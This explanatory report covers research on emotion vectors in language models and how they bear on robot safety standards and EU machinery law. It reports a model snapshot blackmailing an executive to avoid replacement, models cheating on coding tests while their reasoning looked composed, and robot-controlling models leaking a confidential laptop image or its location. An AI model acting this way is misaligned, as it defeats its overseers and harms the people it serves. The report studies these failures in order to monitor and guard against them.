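Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity from the fiftieth token onwards (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear. If m(e) is the average activity for the stories about emotion e, its emotion vector is

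v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m(k)

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main directions in which the model's activity varies on emotionally neutral text. To measure an emotion, they calculate how strongly the model's current activity points along its vector. To steer the model, they add the vector to that activity and observe what changes.

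The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varies. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. This resembles an appraisal step, but the danger is to the user, whereas the robot Maggie's fear concerned only danger to itself.

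Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, whereas the stored fear persists and fades by a tenth at each step. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, so they follow a character's emotions while the model writes a story. But the model can also use earlier text. In another test, users wrote that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector's activation still differed during the description, and the difference was very pronounced just before the model's reply.

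A robot's log of recent events may therefore function as a stored state. If the planner reads a log with twenty failed docking attempts, those failures could keep influencing the planner as long as they stay in the log. Engineers could probably reset the state by clearing the log, but the robot would also lose the facts in it.

### Effects on stated preferences

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

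They then steered the model with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, adding each vector while the model read half of the activities and leaving the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point gain and 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point loss.

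The emotion works like a bonus or penalty on an option. An average bonus of 212 points is too small to make the model prefer fraud to table formatting, which scores 791 points higher, but it could reverse a choice between two nearly equal options. The steering was strong, since each added vector was half the size of the model's typical internal activity. The model also only stated a preference and did not have to carry out the task.

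### Blackmail and cheating

Two of Anthropic's tests involve more serious choices. In the first, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

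The "desperate" vector spiked as the model snapshot reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail. The spike alone would not show that the vector contributed to the choice, because the vector also became active when the model read other people's desperate emails. The steering experiment is stronger evidence, because adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

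Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Designers therefore can't assume that reducing negative emotion makes a model safer.

The second test uses programming tasks that the model cannot complete without cheating. In one of them, the model has to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time, but it can pass the test cases with a shortcut that works only because they share a mathematical property. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered the shortcut, and subsided once the code passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering with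 "calm" reduced it.

The model's text did not always reveal the influence of the emotion vectors. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text contained outbursts in capital letters. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who checked a robot's log for signs of stress could miss this influence.

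A robot's planner can also face demands that it cannot meet honestly. Suppose the home robot must be fully charged by six o'clock and must confirm that the path is clear before it moves, but a person is sitting in front of the charger. The equivalent of cheating would be to photograph the path from an angle that leaves the person out and report that the path is clear. The distance rule would then fail indirectly, through false information. This is only an analogy, because Anthropic's tests involved emails and code.

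### Other models and other doubts

*Gemotions*, an informal replication on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated the blackmail test with the model Gemma 4 31B. The blackmail rate was 86 per cent without steering, 89 per cent with desperation added, 82 per cent with calm added and 91 per cent with calm subtracted. All three changes are small but in the expected direction. About 670 runs per condition would be needed for the reduction from 86 to 82 per cent to exceed two standard errors. The two models' baselines, 22 and 86 per cent, differ far more, so the choice of planner may matter more than its emotional state.

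In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is and how much control it involves. They found that the effects did not simply grow with the emotion's strength, and that certain emotions made the model safer. In multi-step tasks, the biases accumulated across decisions.

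When an emotion's effect rises and then falls as the emotion gets stronger, a limit is harder to set than the cap on fear in the hallway. If a moderate amount of an emotion can be worse than a large one, as with anger in the blackmail test, engineers have to test intermediate strengths as well as the extremes.

Emotional influence also doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) warns that emotional context can alter a model's sequence of decisions even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. A robot in a home or hospital will often hear emotional conversation.

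None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes their interpretation that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the term "functional emotions" covers only a fragment of what emotions do in living things, where they interpret a situation in context and reorganise processing across several systems.

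Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying published standards for deciding when a model really represents something. The evidence that the vectors influence output is strong, but the experiments have not shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotion. This gap matters for the indirect route because Anthropic's experiments show that a vector can change what a model chooses, but not that it would change where a robot looks.

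### Judging a face as safe or dangerous

An emotion vector can at least change how a model interprets what it sees. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from models that process images as well as text. They added a vector wherever the model was processing an image, then asked it for a one-word judgement. In Qwen3-VL, one of these models, some emotions shifted the choice between "safe" and "dangerous". Converted from logarithms, the changes in the odds of "safe" for two sets of photographs were:

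| Vector added | RAF-DB photographs | AffectNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | divided by 13 | divided by 4.1 |
| Fear | divided by 7.2 | divided by 3.1 |
| Happiness | multiplied by 2.2 | multiplied by 1.8 |
| Surprise | multiplied by 2.3 | multiplied by 1.7 |

If the probability of "safe" had started at 50 per cent, adding the fear vector would have reduced it to 12 per cent for the RAF-DB photographs, and adding the happiness vector would have raised it to 68 per cent. Subtracting these vectors had the opposite effects. The disgust and sadness vectors shifted the answer in different directions for the two sets.

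In Xing and colleagues' tests, steering changed an average of 47 per cent of the model's answers about the emotion in the photograph but only 2 per cent of its answers about the person's gender, so it did not simply disrupt the model's vision. Random vectors of the same size had little effect on the answers about emotion. Xing and colleagues list no such control for the question about danger.

The study shows that an emotion-like state can alter a judgement related to safety while the image stays the same. However, it used photographs of faces, not of rooms, traffic or people lying on the floor, and a robot rarely needs to know whether a face is dangerous. The study doesn't show that fear would change an estimate of the distance to a person or the chance of a collision.

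Unlike in the hallway, fear and anger made the model more cautious here, and happiness made it less cautious. A robot in a happy state might therefore need closer checking than one in a fearful state. But caution in response to a face could also harm someone, for example if a care robot mistook a resident's expression of pain for a threat and stayed away.

Xing and colleagues also asked the model what the assistant, or a third person outside the photograph, was feeling. The emotion vector influenced these answers about 70 per cent as much as answers about the person in the photograph. If the same happened with judgements of danger, a robot's alarm about a dog could also change its judgement of the person standing behind the dog.

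### Emotion vectors as a guide to action

In *Emotion2Skill*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built something close to an affect module from emotion vectors. Their system uses the vectors to measure emotions in the language model's activity, but not to steer the model. The model has a library of skills, which are written procedures for common tasks. Before the model chooses one, the system measures 27 emotions, and a small neural network matches the pattern to one of 12 descriptions of an emotional state. If the match is informative enough, the system adds the description to the prompt, and the model takes it into account when choosing a skill. Sudden changes in the measured emotions also help the system find the steps where a skill went wrong, so the model can rewrite it.

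With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system completed 53.1 per cent of household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 47.4 per cent for the best earlier method. In simulated online shopping, it succeeded in 33.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.2 per cent. The gains were similar with a larger model.

Unlike most researchers who tested affect modules on robots, Lin and colleagues compared theirs with a non-emotional signal. When they replaced the 27 emotion vectors with the 27 directions in which the model's activity varied most, success in the household tasks fell to 32.8 per cent. This suggests that the emotion vectors contain something useful for choosing skills, though they leave open whether another learned signal could do as well.

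Wrong emotion readings can harm performance. When the researchers shuffled the readings so that they no longer matched the situations, success fell to 7.8 per cent in online shopping and 24.2 per cent in the household tasks, where a basic agent without any emotion signal achieved 30.7 per cent.

The system can make an agent more careful. In one household task, the emotion signal led the agent to check an appliance before trying to heat something. But the same signal could lead an agent to skip a check, and Lin and colleagues measured success but not safety. On a physical robot, designers could apply one-way coupling by letting the signal add a skill such as "look for people nearby" to the plan but never remove it.

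### Steering a robot's movements

The vision-language-action model that moves the robot might also contain emotion-like states. Researchers have started to steer properties such as speed and height in these models, rather than emotions, with mixed results.

In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a simulated robot arm carry objects higher. In one method, they held 20 artificial neurons that the model associates with the word "up" at a fixed level. At the lower of two levels, the arm carried objects slightly lower than before on the two main tasks, and success on eight other tasks fell from 96 to 63 per cent. At the higher level, the arm almost never completed a task.

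Training worked better. By adjusting 256 numbers, Tcheng and Zhu raised the carrying height by about 12 centimetres on one of the two main tasks, with a success rate of 92 per cent across both. However, the success rate on the eight other tasks fell to 24 per cent. They also trained an adjustment of the same size with a different algorithm and scaled it back to 60 per cent. This raised the carrying height by only about 3 centimetres, but the success rate on the other tasks was 93 per cent.

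Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found equally large differences between models. Changing a single internal feature measurably reduced the success of the OpenVLA model. In π0.5, the part that processes images and language hardly responded to such changes, while the part that generates movements failed under almost all the edits they selected by score.

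The name given to an internal direction may therefore not match its effect on movement. Adding a "calm" vector to the network that controls an arm might do nothing, or it might make the arm fail while holding a cup of hot tea. Developers who want a calmer robot would do better to steer the planner, because a check can still stop a bad decision before it reaches the motors.

### An office robot with a low battery

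The case closest to the home robot's dilemma is an October 2025 study by Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs. They connected several language models to a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The model chose simple actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photograph, docking or sending a message. The main test was whether the robot could find and deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the robot remotely completed 95 per cent.

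The researchers also tested how the robot behaved under pressure. They led the model to believe that its battery was running low and its charger was broken, then asked it to share confidential material from an unattended laptop in exchange for a repair. The outcome depended on the model:

- Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop.
- GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen, but gave the laptop's exact location.

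The robots may have revealed the secret for reasons other than a low battery. Sharrock and colleagues point out that Claude may not have understood that the material was confidential. Claude's message supports this explanation, because it described the screen as what looked like an email inbox and didn't mention a confidential document. GPT-5 gave the location only after the person offered to come and close the laptop, so its answer is also consistent with an attempt to stop the leak.

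Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a robot that had a full battery and a working charger, so readers cannot tell whether the pressure made any difference. They also describe individual exchanges but do not report how often each model gave way. A better test would vary the battery level and the sensitivity of the document separately. If a low battery raised the disclosure rate from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 runs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

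The idea for the test came from an accident during early development, when the robot's battery was running out and its charging dock malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control. After repeated failures to dock, the model produced pages of melodramatic text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. The researchers could not recreate this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

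A robot's dramatic language is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The episode looks far more alarming than the calm reasoning in Anthropic's coding test, but the report describes no harmful action resulting from it. Nobody measured the model's emotion vectors during the episode, and a model trained on fiction and jokes might continue a comic text simply because it has started one.

The physical hazards that Sharrock and colleagues describe had more ordinary causes and did not depend on how calm the planner was. Models that had no information that the robot was wheeled tried to drive it down stairs. On another occasion, a model drove the robot up to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, but controlled it poorly and sent it over the edge. A person at the bottom would have been in danger in both cases.

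The evidence therefore doesn't show whether emotion vectors affect how a robot behaves. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the vectors but observed only text, and Sharrock and colleagues observed a physical robot without measuring or changing its vectors. To find out, researchers could run the proposed test with a dummy, using a model whose internals they can access to plan the route, and steer that model with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors. They would also have to test random vectors of the same size, since any strong disturbance might make a robot drive badly.

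### Monitoring, training and outside limits

Anthropic suggests measuring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in desperation can trigger closer scrutiny of its output. On a robot, a monitor could raise an alarm before the planner sends a command, because the activity of the vectors just before the model's reply is strongly correlated with the emotion of the reply (r = 0.87). The monitor could also detect desperation that does not show in the text, and it would not need a list of every possible kind of misconduct.

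The readings are noisy, however. Lin and colleagues checked their vectors on short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The strongest vector matched one of the labels for 37 per cent of the texts, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses. The "desperate" vector can also respond to another person's desperation, so a monitor should measure the model's activity while it prepares its reply, not while it processes a distressed resident's speech.

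False alarms would be common even with a much better detector. Suppose one decision in a thousand is unsafe, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the unsafe decisions but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. The response to an alarm should therefore be mild, such as driving more slowly or asking a person to confirm the plan. An automatic shutdown would be a bad choice for a robot helping somebody who has fallen.

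Monitoring also requires access to the model's internal activity. A robot manufacturer that uses a model over the internet usually receives only text, and would have to rely on the model's developer for the readings.

A second option is to train models to stay calm. Anthropic suggests teaching them not to associate failed tests with desperation, and including more examples of composure under pressure in their training text. This is plausible because steering toward "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. But steering a finished model is different from training a new one, and too much calm could be harmful. In the Tylenol example, the fall in "calm" and the rise in "afraid" reflected a real emergency. A care robot trained to stay calm might respond to an overdose with no more urgency than to a missed meal.

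Removing the emotion vectors altogether would have a drawback too, because it can make a model worse at recognising people's emotions. When Xing and colleagues removed them from Qwen3-VL while it processed photographs, its accuracy at this task fell from 99 to 81 per cent on one set and to 78 per cent on the other. A robot without these representations might be less affected by fear, but it might also be worse at noticing that somebody is afraid of it.

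Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representation intact and teach the model to mask it, a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. In the coding test, for example, a developer who penalised every outburst in capital letters could end up with a model that cheats just as often but writes calmly. Training the model to keep the monitor's "desperate" reading low could cause the same problem, because the model might learn to represent the same pressure in a way that the monitor doesn't measure. Developers could avoid this by using the readings to decide when a person should review the robot's plan, but not as a training target.

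An external filter, such as the safety layers for vision-language-action models, works without finding or interpreting the model's emotions. It doesn't protect against the harm in the office, though, because sending a photograph involves no dangerous movement. A robot that handles private information needs a similar check on its messages, in a separate program that the language model cannot override. That check would have to cover text as well as pictures, or it would block Claude's photograph but let through GPT-5's directions to the laptop.

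## What safety standards and product law require

Robot safety standards and product law rely mainly on safety functions, such as an emergency stop, that work independently of the system that chooses the robot's actions. The manufacturer has to show that these functions are reliable and that other software can't interfere with them. An affect module counts as other software, so the rules restrict what it may change. They place much looser limits on how it influences the robot's choice among permitted actions.

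### Safety functions and reliability levels

The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the standard's definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", and gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, while a sensor can trigger a protective stop when somebody comes too close.

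The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers further safety functions that monitor the robot's speed, keep it separated from people, and limit its force and stopping distance.

For the home robot, engineers could make "stop before coming within half a metre of a person" a safety function because they can define both the hazard and the safe state. They could not do the same with "give the battery no more weight than it deserves", which specifies neither a hazard nor a safe state.

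IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest, according to the software company Spyrosoft. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 requires dangerous failures to average less than one per 100,000 hours, and each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten. ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, uses performance levels from a to e instead. Level d has the same upper limit as SIL 2, one dangerous failure per million hours.

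That is about 114 years for one robot running continuously, but 10,000 such robots at that limit would have about 88 dangerous failures a year on average. Each failure would leave a robot without a working safety function, and someone would get hurt only if they needed that function before anyone noticed the failure.

Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a sensor will fail, but software doesn't wear out, so the standard also calls for more rigorous development at higher levels. In its guide for assessors, the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, accepts safety requirements written in structured language at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends formal methods, which describe the software mathematically.

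A high level doesn't make the robot's decisions better. A speed monitor that never failed would still have allowed the retreat in the hallway, as long as the robot stayed below the speed limit.

### Keeping other software out

Suppose the home robot's separation monitor and its affect module run on the same processor. If a bug in the affect module can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time, the monitor is only as dependable as the affect module. The engineers then have to develop the affect module to the monitor's standard too, which is hardly possible if it is a neural network. They can avoid this by proving that the affect module cannot interfere with the monitor.

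Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors should look for a clear distinction between safety and non-safety functions, a justification for how the developers divided the software, and evidence that the parts don't interfere with each other. The guide also calls for protecting the safety function's settings against corruption, unauthorised changes, and values that are out of range or arrive at the wrong time.

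Several other items in the guide cover problems that an affect module can cause. Developers have to consider the worst-case running time and "livelock", in which a program stays busy without making progress, as when every bark restarted the risk check. The guide also recommends special attention to power management requirements, which would apply to a low-battery state.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes an accident that shows why an independent safety function matters. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber was using its own braking system instead of Volvo's, and the car braked only a fraction of a second before hitting her. Volvo's system might not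 have saved her either, but it would not have depended on Uber's software settling on a classification.

### Applying this to an affect module

The safest arrangement for the home robot is to run the separation monitor on its own processor, with direct control over power to the motors. The affect module runs on the main computer and can only request movements. IEC 61508 does not require separate processors, and its software part (IEC, 2010) has an annex on preventing interference between programs on a single computer. But separate processors make it much simpler to show that the affect module can't interfere with the monitor, because a program can't overwrite memory it has no connection to.

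Running the monitor on a separate processor is of little use if both computers depend on a camera that the affect module can turn towards a barking dog. The 61508 Association asks for an analysis of common causes, which are single events that could disable several protections. A laser scanner fixed to the robot's base would avoid this shared failure, because the affect module couldn't turn it. But a scanner that covers only one horizontal plane could miss an arm hanging over the edge of a sofa, so the monitor may need a second fixed sensor.

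The affect module should have no write access to the half-metre limit. If the designers want fear to increase the distance, as one-way coupling allows, the module can send a request r, and the monitor can calculate the margin m itself:

m = max(0.5, min(r, 1.0))

A request for 0.2 metres leaves the margin at 0.5, a request for 0.8 raises it to 0.8, and a faulty request for 70 raises it only to 1.0. The monitor should raise the margin gradually, so that a sudden fear response doesn't make the robot lurch backwards. If requests stop arriving, the monitor can return the margin to 0.5.

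The two computers still share a battery, so the main computer must shut down while enough charge remains to run the monitor and the brakes, even if the low-battery state strongly favours driving to the charger.

### Safety functions that use machine learning

IEC 61508 works less well when the safety function itself contains a neural network, such as one that detects people. According to Ladkin, the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers can't analyse, and statistical evidence for such software is controversial.

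The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance. Egawa and Mariani presented its main design patterns while it was still a draft. In one pattern, a supervisor with fixed constraints restricts a learned component to a safe subset of its actions, much as a control barrier function does. This pattern also appears in the contents list of the report sold by Standards Australia.

Ladkin points out that TR 5469 contains no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a guide to good practice. He also argues that it describes AI as a model that an algorithm uses to make a prediction, which doesn't fit adaptive controllers that send commands directly to a machine. The description also doesn't fit an affect module that changes a robot's speed or steering.

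### Which ISO standard covers which robot

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 replaced the 2011 edition. It clarifies the requirements for safety functions, divides robots into two classes for this purpose and adds a method for measuring the maximum force of Class I robots. It also includes material from ISO/TS 15066, the specification on which the speed limits in Hagane and Venture's experiment were based. Most of the rest of ISO/TS 15066 is now in ISO 10218-2.

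ISO 10218 does not apply to home robots. It is written for workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults, so its assumptions don't hold in a home with a toddler. ISO also lists service robots and consumer products among the standard's exclusions.

ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and care homes. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision deals with hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of human–robot collaboration. In the article, the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this omission is a problem.

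Cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall. ISO is drafting a standard for these robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It justified the project by noting that its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover these hazards. The draft excludes household robots, for which it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. According to Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard is due around mid-2028.

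A fourth document, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set out what industrial and service robots have in common.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Personal and professional service robots | Final draft in June 2026; will replace the 2014 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |
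| ISO 25874 | Industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow these standards, but the law is binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

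The regulation comes close to requiring one-way coupling. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A fear state would clearly break this rule if it cut the distance the robot keeps from people from 0.5 to 0.2 metres, but it could raise the distance to 1 metre unless the change itself caused a hazard.

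Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. These requirements would not have prevented the retreat in the hallway, because the hallway is part of the home robot's defined movement space.

The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, as well as misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Children can be expected to startle a robot to see it run away, so the manufacturer of a robot with artificial fear should test what it does after repeated provocation, with people standing behind it.

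A European Union regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning. The EU's reasons are that such systems are opaque and depend on data. Software that can't learn or evolve is exempt. An affect module that learns new fears needs no such assessment if it performs no safety function. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a person detector that learned from images at the factory and never changes afterwards, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

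The manufacturer must also enable software-based safety systems to record data on their decisions, and must keep the data for one year. After an accident, that log might show that the separation monitor permitted a movement, but not that the robot requested it because of a fear gain of 2. A careful manufacturer would therefore record the affective state too.

Many of the robots in affect research fall outside the regulation. It excludes machines designed for military purposes, such as the helicopter in Arkin's simulation, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner would normally count as an appliance, but a humanoid that helps people out of bed is harder to classify.

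### The 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI that would have applied to some machines alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this overlap. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

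The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not perform a safety function.

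A low-battery state that sends the robot to its charger probably has no safety purpose under this definition. It could still qualify as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger somebody, but the most worrying cases involve no malfunction. Artificial fear might qualify more easily, because a manufacturer could say its purpose is to protect property, namely the robot. That would be an odd result, because fear could lead the robot to put a person at risk.

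### Harmful choices at low speed

Limits on force, speed and distance address the usual ways a moving machine injures people, but a robot can do serious harm while staying within all of them. For example, a resident who has fallen might ask a home robot to bring a phone. If the robot's battery is at 4 per cent, it might instead drive slowly to its charger, keeping more than a metre away from the resident. Its speed, separation and force functions would detect no violation, even though the resident is still on the floor without a phone.

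The Machinery Regulation might still cover this case through the risk assessment, especially if the manufacturer sells the robot as a helper after falls. The manufacturer could then define a safety function such as "send an alarm before leaving a person who has fallen" and run it on the separate processor, where the low-battery state couldn't cancel it. Sending the alarm reliably is fairly easy, but recognising the fall probably requires machine learning, which again raises the problem of verifying a neural network.

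Authorities can also act after a product goes on sale. If a machine meets every requirement but still presents a risk, a member state must require the company responsible to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. But someone must first notice a pattern in the machine's behaviour, and a robot that sometimes leaves when it should stay may seem unhelpful rather than dangerous.

Research on humanoid safety also focuses on physical hazards, the subject of most of the 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025). Recent work in that area concentrates on avoiding collisions, making robots more compliant on contact, and coping with falls and hardware faults. Fewer studies dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions, and the review found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Progress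 on physical safety would not necessarily stop a robot from choosing its charger over a resident, because that choice involves neither a collision nor a fault.

### Artificial emotion in the rules

Neither the Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems nor the published scopes of these ISO standards mention artificial emotion. The regulation does require manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress of working with a machine. Where relevant, they must also adapt autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through gestures and facial expressions, and to communicate what they are about to do and why. These rules are relevant to emotional expression, but a robot can comply with them without an affective state that influences its choices.

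The 2026 amendment uses the word "emotion" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but the entry is for systems that recognise human emotions. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, by Prather of the standards organisation ASTM, lists "emotional influence" among the risks that existing standards overlook, together with balance and untrained users. The phrase probably refers to a robot's effect on people's emotions, so it would cover a resident's attachment to a care robot but not the effect of artificial fear on the robot's route.

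A manufacturer can fill part of this gap without waiting for a new rule. For a companion robot with an "emotion engine", it could state in the safety documents which movements the engine influences, which sensors it can redirect, and whether any of its states can change a speed or distance limit. It could also include safety test results both with the robot calm and with each emotion at its maximum.
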